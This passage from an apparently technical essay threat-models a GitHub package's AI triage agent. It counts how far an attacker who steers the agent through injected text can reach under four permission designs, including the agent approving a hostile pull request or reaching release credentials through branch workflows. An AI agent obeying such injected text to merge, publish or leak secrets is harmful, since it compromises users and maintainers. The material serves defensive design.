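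SpecterOps also relays Google's account of a real intrusion. The attackers controlled a GitHub account and extracted a service account's token from a GitHub secret. They used that token to take over an Amazon cloud role that trusted GitHub through OpenID Connect, which gave them access to the victim's production systems. Somebody who checked each setting separately could easily have missed how they combined.

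### Four designs for the package

Twelve permissions cover what matters in the package. A workflow or instruction file is "in force" if it is on the main branch. "Deploy" means updating the package's website, which the release job also does.

In the first design, the agent, the CI jobs and a maintainer all use one administrator account. The second adds protected rules for merging that also apply to administrators. The third gives the agent, the tests and the releases separate identities but leaves the main branch unprotected. The fourth uses both measures and gives release credentials only to jobs running on the protected main branch.

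The counts rest on these assumptions:

- The attacker can make any request that the agent's identity permits and run any code in its sandbox. In designs 3 and 4, the sandbox holds no other identity's credentials.
- GitHub, the registry and the runners enforce their rules as documented.
- CI tests every branch the agent pushes. In designs 3 and 4, each test job has a read-only token, no secrets and a fresh runner.
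- One release job builds, publishes and deploys whatever is on main. In designs 3 and 4, only this job has the credentials to do so, and it shares no cache or runner with other jobs.
- In designs 3 and 4, only maintainers can approve changes or change platform rules. The agent's account and the workflows can do neither.
- Maintainers recognise hostile changes. They do not run unreviewed code, or agents of their own, on computers that hold their logins.
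- The package's dependencies are honest.
- In design 4, every change to main needs a maintainer's approval, the agent loads its instructions only from main, and no rule exempts the agent.

| Permission | 1. Shared administrator | 2. Shared administrator, protected rules | 3. Separate identities, no protected rules | 4. Both measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the code | Own | Own | Own | Own |
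| Push a branch | Own | Own | Own | Own |
| Comment | Own | Own | Own | Own |
| Run code in tests | Own | Own | Through the test job | Through the test job |
| Change workflows in force | Own | By changing a rule | Own | No |
| Change instruction files in force | Own | By changing a rule | Own | No |
| Approve | Own | Own | No | No |
| Merge | Own | By changing a rule | Own | No |
| Publish | Own | Own | Through the release job | No |
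| Deploy | Own | Own | Through the release job | No |
| Read release credentials | Own | Own | Through the release job | No |
| Change platform rules | Own | Own | No | No |
| **Reach** | **12** | **12** | **10** | **4** |

The second design shows why protected rules are not enough. The rules initially withhold three permissions, but the shared account is an administrator's, so the attacker can switch the rules off and gain all three. The attacker does not need to do this, because the same account already holds the publishing credential.

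In the third design, separate identities fail for a different reason. The agent has no publishing credential, but it can still push to main, and the release job runs whatever code is there, so the agent can write the code that uses the credential. It cannot approve changes or alter platform rules, but an attacker who can already publish has little need to do either.

In the fourth design, the agent cannot write anything that the release job executes, so the arrow between them disappears. Its four remaining permissions are roughly those of anyone with a free account, who can read a public package, push to a fork, comment, and have CI test a pull request. An attacker who controls the agent therefore gains little beyond the credibility of its name, as long as its token cannot read anything private.

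### How sensitive the counts are

Tying the release credentials to the protected branch greatly reduces the agent's reach. Suppose the maintainers protect main but store the credentials as secrets for the whole repository, and the agent pushes its branches to that repository. A workflow on one of those branches could then read the credentials, so the agent could publish and deploy without merging anything, and its reach would be 7. If the agent worked from a fork instead, its reach would go back to 4.

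The assumption about approvals matters even more. If the agent's account has write access and its approvals count, an attacker can open a pull request from a second, free account and have the agent approve and merge it, without either account approving its own change. Code-owner rules would still protect the workflows and instruction files, but hostile code would get into the release job. The agent's reach would rise from 4 to 9.

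Staged writes leave the count at 4, because the agent can still comment through the posting job even though it no longer has permission to comment itself. If that job accepts only three standard replies, the attacker can do much less than the job's permission to comment allows, but just counting arrows doesn't capture this difference.

The count of 4 also depends on the maintainers, who read the agent's pull requests and act on them. Modelling them as programs that obey every request would add an arrow from the agent to their accounts and raise the count to 12. In Miller's terms, 4 is a behaviour-based bound, which holds only while the maintainers review changes properly.

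### Stress on the fourth design

Five changes in circumstances test the design.

| Change | Arrow or starting point | Attacker's reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A reviewer believes a hostile pull request | Agent to reviewer, then to the release job | 11 |
| A dependency turns malicious | Dependency's publisher to the release job | 7 |
| Somebody steals a maintainer's account | The attacker starts from the maintainer's identity | 12 for an administrator |
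| Model costs run away | No new arrow | 4 |
| Several agents share one identity | Each agent to everything the shared account may do | 10 if one agent may merge unreviewed |

A deceived reviewer can give the attacker everything except control of platform rules. She approves and merges the change, which may include a workflow or an instruction file, and the release job runs it. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) describes how an attacker may lead a person to approve, without scrutiny, an action the agent has presented as urgent. The system's permissions then authorise an action the organisation never intended.

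If releases required a second person's approval, no reviewer could authorise one alone. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) includes a general form of this measure, in which a delegation is valid only if n of m principals authorise it. The second person should read the change itself, because a summary written by the agent could deceive both reviewers. If both miss the fault, the attacker still reaches the release job.

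A malicious dependency bypasses the merge rules if the release job downloads its newest version automatically. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) describes the same weakness in workflows that refer to an action by a movable label. Malicious code in the release job can read the credentials, publish and deploy, which adds three permissions to the original four.

The maintainers can remove the arrow by pinning every dependency to exact contents and reviewing updates. Splitting the build from the upload takes the credentials away from the dependency, which reduces the count to 6. Publishing and deploying remain reachable because the upload job sends out whatever file the build produced. *Granite* (2025) presents a research tool that enforces GitHub permissions for each step of a job instead of the whole job. This would restrict what a malicious step can do to the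 repository, but the paper lists control over other secrets as future work, so the tool does not yet protect a stored publishing token.

An attacker who steals an administrator's account can change the rules and needs no arrow from the agent. Strong login protection makes the theft less likely, and keeping administrative rights off everyday accounts reduces what the thief gains. But a stolen account without those rights is still dangerous, because the agent can open a hostile pull request and the stolen account can approve it. If the stolen account belongs to a code owner, the count is then 11. Maintainers can prevent this by requiring two people to approve any change the agent wrote, but a project with one maintainer cannot do so.

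A stranger can already run up the model bill just by submitting text that the agent reads, even if the model always refuses the instructions in it. At the prices Isbarov and colleagues measured, 1,000 pull requests telling the agent to keep working would cost about $1,110 if the model obeyed and $320 if it refused.

The maintainers need spending limits, both per run and per day, that are outside the agent's control. *PACE* (2026) describes capabilities with a budget and an expiry date. The system derives these capabilities only from the authenticated request, so text the model generates cannot widen them. With a daily limit, an attacker who exhausts the budget can stop the triage agent until the next day but cannot run up an unlimited bill.

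Sharing an identity does not raise the count if every agent needs the same three permissions. But suppose the maintainers add an agent that merges dependency updates without review. If it shares the triage agent's account, a stranger who steers the triage agent can use the same exemption from review, and the count returns to 10. SpecterOps similarly looks for GitHub Apps installed on every repository in an organisation, because one compromised credential would affect them all.

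A separate account for each agent removes this arrow, but another may remain if the agents obey each other's messages. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models are especially prone to obeying such messages because developers generally do not train them to question the authority of whoever prompts them. The merging agent should therefore take requests only from the hosting service's records.

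Removing one of an agent's routes to a resource does not cut off access if another route remains. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that deliberately keeps an agent available after an owner revokes one delegation, as long as an independent authorisation path remains. This is useful when several teams share an agent, but after an attack the maintainers need to recalculate the whole graph to check that they have removed every path. They also have to interrupt running tasks, because an agent that checked its permissions only at the start could keep using ones they have since withdrawn.

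### Likelihood, severity and time to detection

The count treats every route as equally likely. In the third design, an attacker who controls the agent can publish without anyone's help, while in the fourth the attacker must also deceive a reviewer. Snyder's work on conspiracy measures part of this difference. He proved that the smallest number of subjects who must act to transfer a right equals the number of points on a shortest path in a second graph, built from the first. More participants usually make an attack harder, but the number does not measure how easily each can be deceived.

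It also gives a comment the same weight as a release. An identity that can only publish has a reach of 1, but it is far more dangerous than the agent in the fourth design. *Bounded Agents* (2026) includes severity by giving each resource r a weight, blast(r), between 0 and 1. A principal may use r only if the resource is within its scope and

blast(r) ≤ β_max − β_consumed

where β_max is its total budget and β_consumed is what it has already used. The system charges the budget before each action. Suppose the maintainers set the agent's budget at 0.3, a comment at 0.01 and a release at 1. The agent could post at most 30 comments and could never publish, even if a configuration mistake gave it permission. Somebody still has to choose the weights, and a comment that falsely tells users a security hole is fixed may deserve far more than 0.01.

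Finally, the count does not depend on how long an attack goes unnoticed, although the damage often does. Cline's unauthorised release was available for about eight hours. If users installed the package 500 times an hour, a hostile release would reach 4,000 installations in that time, but only 250 if the maintainers withdrew it within half an hour. It would therefore be worth alerting all the maintainers to every new release from outside the pipeline, even though this does not remove any arrows.

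### The finished threat model

The threat model for the fourth design consists of the assumptions above and the table below. The adversary is anyone who can supply text that the agent reads, and the maintainers assume that this person may control everything the agent does.

| Asset | Route | Measure | Remaining risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Releases | Hostile code enters main or a dependency, and the release job runs it | Required review, pinned dependencies, release jobs only from main, no shared cache | Reviewers miss the fault, or a reviewed dependency is already harmful |
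| Publishing credentials | A test job or the agent's branch reads or requests them | OpenID Connect, tied to the release environment and main | Hostile code in the release job uses them while it runs |
| Workflows and platform rules | The agent edits a workflow or uses an administrator's account | Code-owner review, no administrative rights for the agent, daily comparison of settings | Somebody steals an administrator's account |
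| The agent's instructions | A pull request or dependency supplies an instruction file | Load instructions only from main, before any project code runs, and require owner review | A maintainer merges a harmful line that looks reasonable |
| Private reports and logs | The agent quotes them in a public comment | A token that reads only public material, or a rule that tracks what the agent has read | A maintainer approves an exception that reveals too much |
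| Users' trust in the project | The agent posts false or misleading comments | Staged writes, fixed labels and standard replies | A permitted reply is wrong for that issue |
| Model budget and computing time | Strangers start many runs or make one run continue | Spending and time limits per run and per day | The agent stops work when the budget runs out |
| Maintainers' time | The agent opens many plausible pull requests | A limit on open pull requests across all runs | Reviewers spend time on useless changes |
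| The ability to trace and stop an agent | Several agents or people share one account | One account per agent, with logs the agent cannot alter | The log identifies the agent but not the text that steered it |
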